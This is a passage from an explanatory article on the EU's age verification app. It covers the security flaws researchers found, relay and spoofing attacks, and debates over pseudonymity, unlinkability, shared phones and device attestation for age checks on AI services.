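The European Union has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced that the EU's age verification app was technically ready. In *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026), the Commission asked member states to make the app available by the end of the year, either on its own or inside European Digital Identity Wallets, the phone wallets that member states are due to offer their citizens. It also recommended independent security testing and promised a list of approved providers.

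The app may soon matter for AI. Burt (2026) reports in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* that the proposed EU KIDS Act would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services, and that the identity wallets would be the long-term way to do them.

Google added zero-knowledge age proofs to its Wallet in 2025 and released the code for others to use. Apple's Wallet can also tell an app or website that the holder of a digital ID is over a given age without sending the rest of the ID, though Apple introduced this using a simpler method, which reveals a signed fact. None of this yet helps people when OpenAI or Anthropic asks them for ID.

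### What researchers found in the EU app

After von der Leyen presented the EU app, Paul Moore, a British security consultant, said he broke into it in under two minutes. According to heise's *EU age verification app*, he found that the app protected its PIN poorly, and that an attacker with the phone could reset the limit on wrong guesses by editing a settings file, or switch off the fingerprint check. Another researcher, Baptiste Robert, confirmed the findings. According to TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem*, the app also stored photos and biometric data on the phone without encryption.

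The Commission replied that the researchers had tested an outdated demonstration version, which the researchers denied. It later said that the version it had called final was also a demonstration. It said an update on 17 April had fixed the unencrypted storage. These were faults in one program, and the Commission could repair them without changing the design. Researchers found them quickly because the Commission had published the code. The cryptographer Olivier Blazy praised that decision, though he thought the code fell short of the expected security standard.

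In July, Moore got past a newer version in two ways that are harder to fix. TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* (2026) reports that he built two browser extensions within minutes using Anthropic's Claude. One imitated the Android app but skipped the ID scan. The other forwarded the code that a website displays to a real phone elsewhere, which returned a genuine signature within seconds.

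Neither replay protection nor tying the credential to a device stops this forwarding, known as a relay attack, because the distant phone that holds the credential answers the fresh question itself. Unlinkability makes the attack harder to detect, since the website can't tell that thousands of visitors' proofs come from one phone. A per-service tag would reveal this, because all of the phone's proofs to that website would carry the same number.

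Moore concludes that anonymous age verification "doesn't work" and expects legislators to respond to its failures by requiring people to prove who they are. The Commission told TechRadar that it also relies on parents and that the app is meant to prevent children's "unintended exposure" to inappropriate content. The British tracking data support the Commission on that narrower aim. But the aim fits younger children better than teenagers attached to chatbots, the group that chatbot laws are mainly meant to protect.

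Other researchers object to the app for the opposite reason. Anja Lehmann of the Hasso Plattner Institute, a German computing institute, points out that the app relies on pseudonyms, which could let website operators link a person's activity over long periods. Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg considers unlinkability a precondition for real privacy. The Commission can't fully satisfy both Lehmann and Moore, because a tag that makes a shared phone detectable also lets websites link a person's activity. It could make each tag last only a day or a week, which would limit the linking to that period and still make it easy to spot a phone used to verify thousands of people.

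Some critics doubt that the app is worth building. Lehmann sees little use for a separate app alongside the planned identity wallets, and thinks it falls short of established standards on important security points. Tibor Jager of the University of Wuppertal calls the checks "trivial to circumvent" with a VPN and would rather teach children to use the internet safely. Thomas Lohninger of the digital-rights group Epicenter.works wants the Commission to enforce its existing online laws first.

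### What the mathematics can't fix

Blazy pointed out that after he proves he is over 18 with the EU app, his nephew could borrow the phone, unlock the app and use it to pass as an adult. The proof shows that an adult's credential is on the phone, but not who is using the phone. A fingerprint check helps only if the adult isn't willing to unlock the app for the child. A website could require a face scan at each visit, but that would bring back the collection of personal data that the proof was meant to avoid.

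A tag limits each adult to one account per service, but it won't stop him from giving that account to a child. This may be tolerable for a chatbot that only becomes less romantic with minors. But when a model can write working exploits, proof that a user has been vetted gives little assurance if he can rent it out, so the company has more reason to require a name and watch for unusual use.

Some adults can't get a credential because they have no passport or entry in a national register, or because their country hasn't launched a wallet. A service has to treat them as children or offer another check, such as a face scan or an uploaded document. If 2% of a chatbot's 100 million users uploaded a document, its contractor would receive two million documents, nearly thirty times the number of users in Discord's estimate. So the company would still need strict deletion rules even if almost everybody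 used a credential.

The last difficulty is that the device key is useful only if the issuer knows that it sits in a secure chip and that the user hasn't modified the app, as Moore did when he removed the ID scan. The issuer will usually ask the phone's manufacturer or the operating system's maker to confirm this. People with older phones, modified versions of Android or only a Linux laptop may be unable to prove their age, even with valid documents. Apple and Google would also gain considerable power over which devices are accepted. Moore says even strict device checks wouldn't stop the relay attack, because the phone that signs the proof is genuine.
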